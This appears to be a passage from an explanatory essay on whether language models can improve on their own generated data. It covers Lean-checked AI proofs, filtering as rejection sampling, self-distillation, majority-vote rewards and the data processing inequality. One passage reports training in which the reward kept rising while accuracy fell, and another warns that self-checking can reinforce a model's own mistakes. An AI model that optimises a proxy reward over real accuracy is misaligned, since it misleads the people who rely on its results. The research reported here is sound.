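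Mathematical proof is the clearest case. In the programming language Lean, people and AI systems write theorems and proofs as code, and a component called the kernel checks each proof against its statement. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that if a proof passes, nobody has to read it to know that it establishes the statement.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien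 craziness". The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood the proof.

Lean had nevertheless checked the proof. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the formal version has 475 files, covers the full statement and proves several major earlier theorems from scratch. Lean's kernel only follows rules and could not have come up with the construction, but it can tell a valid proof from an invalid one even when experts cannot yet follow the argument.

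People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs. Lean would also accept a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem. Lean can check only what someone has formalized, and Fortnow (2026) notes in *OpenAI Math Collection* that many results in the October release had no Lean version. He also quotes OpenAI's warning that some of those "could have issues".

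The same verdicts can serve as rewards in training. He and colleagues cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained on millions of automatically formalized problems. Lean stays equally reliable as the student improves, whereas a human judge may no longer be able to follow the student's work. But many tasks have no such checker, so Li and colleagues expect the fastest progress in mathematics and code, and slower progress in open-ended writing or difficult safety judgements.

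### Blalock's explanation of useful generated data

The machine learning researcher Davis Blalock asks in an essay how one language model's output can improve another model, or even the model that wrote it, despite the data processing inequality. Blalock considers three explanations:

- **Distillation.** A better model such as GPT-4 writes the data, and its own training data contained more information than the student's.
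- **Regularization.** Generated data can impose a useful assumption. For example, adding copies of the data with random noise in the inputs turns ordinary linear regression into ridge regression, which can predict better without any new information.
- **Filtering.** The developer generates many examples and discards those that do not look like the intended data.

Blalock considers filtering the most general explanation and compares it to rejection sampling, a statistical method that draws samples from one distribution and discards some so that the rest follow another. Filtering works only if the model sometimes produces every kind of example the developer wants. The filter must also identify good examples and, ideally, correct for kinds the model produces too often or too rarely.

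A short calculation shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose a filter accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83%.

If the model is right only 1% of the time, 17% of the outputs that pass the filter are correct. If it is right 90% of the time, over 99% are correct, compared with 90% without a filter. This agrees with Blalock's predictions that a very bad generator cannot be used efficiently, that a better filter should produce a better student, and that filtering matters less as the generator improves.

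*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) supports the prediction about filter quality. It repeatedly trained a code model on whichever of the model's own programs passed an automatic test. With a strict test, the model improved further with each round. The gain rose roughly in proportion to the share of accepted programs that were correct. Eight attempts per task with the strict test gave better results than 32 with a looser one.

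Blalock concludes that with a good enough generator and filter, developers can create unlimited data and "aren't limited by" the inequality. Such a setup can produce unlimited data, but that data need not contain unlimited information. Someone who already knows a coin is fair learns nothing more about it by tossing it, however many times. The inequality also still applies once the filter is counted as a source of information. A reader commenting on Blalock's essay made this point about one of its examples, Impossible Distillation. That method combined four models and a human description of the task, and the reader expected repeated rounds to bring smaller gains as the student absorbed the information in those sources.

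Gwern's *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* describes other sources of information. An old model's output may reflect training data that no longer exist or private documents that a user gave it. Human choices also add information, up to 10 bits when someone picks the best of 1,024 outputs.

### Self-improvement without an outside check

Some models improve even without a filter. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on these solutions without checking any of them. The model then solved 55.3% of test problems on the first attempt, up from 42.4%.

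Zhang and colleagues explain this by how the model chooses each token. At some points in a program, only one token is correct. At others, such as the start of a function, several approaches could work and variety helps. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, but the same temperature applies at both kinds of point. Adjusting it on the original model never raised the score above 43.5%. Training on samples drawn at an altered temperature, with the least likely tokens removed, made the model less likely to choose a wrong token where only one is correct, while leaving it several options elsewhere.

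In one test, the score rose to 48.1% even though about 62% of the training samples contained no usable code and many turned into gibberish. Blalock's account of filtering cannot explain this result. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had abilities that its usual way of choosing tokens did not bring out.

Another method rewards the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 70 of them it gives the right answer with probability 0.6, and on the other 30 with probability 0.4, so it is right 54% of the time. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that this reward pushes probabilities above one half towards 1 and those below one half towards 0. The model's accuracy rises to 70%, but asking the original model each question many times and taking the majority answer would give the same accuracy. Training only removes the need for repeated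 sampling. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, and state that it cannot create information the model lacks.

He and colleagues found sharpening in practice when they trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its first answer, right or wrong. On a large set of problems, rewarding the majority answer at first worked as well as rewarding the correct one, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes such failures to changes that affect every problem at once, such as a preference for one answer. Every problem's vote can reinforce such a preference, so it grows faster than anything the model learns about a single problem.

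A model can do better by examining its solutions instead of counting them. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) improved Qwen3 models in mathematics, science and coding by keeping only solutions that passed the model's own checks. It also warns that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes, since a model may accept the errors it makes.

None of these results refutes the bound. A counterexample would be a model that, after closed-loop training, contained information about the target that no amount of computation could have extracted from the earlier model. Higher test scores do not show that. Zhang and colleagues also supplied programming problems and tried out settings on the test whose results they report, so a little outside information entered their loop.

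Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, show how a model can make outside information more usable. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rephrase a collection of documents many times, then trained the same model on the rephrased versions. Its score on questions about the documents rose by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% after training on the originals. The rephrased versions contained no new facts about the documents, but the model learned more from them. Models that had already trained on the documents did not write more helpful versions, so repeating the process would probably bring little further gain.

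Li and colleagues' criterion, applied strictly, gives I(T;S | Zₜ) = 0 for Lean, because the axioms already determine every result Lean returns. Lean instead supplies reliable computation, as the rules of the game did for AlphaZero. Gwern makes the same argument about a language model that learns from the games of a strong chess program.

Unit tests that describe what a customer wants contain facts that the model could not have computed. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* distinguishes searching for the consequences of existing data from making new observations. With enough computation, a closed loop could in principle keep improving a model's proofs or chess if it avoided reinforcing its own errors, but it could not supply a new observation, such as a particular patient's blood pressure today.
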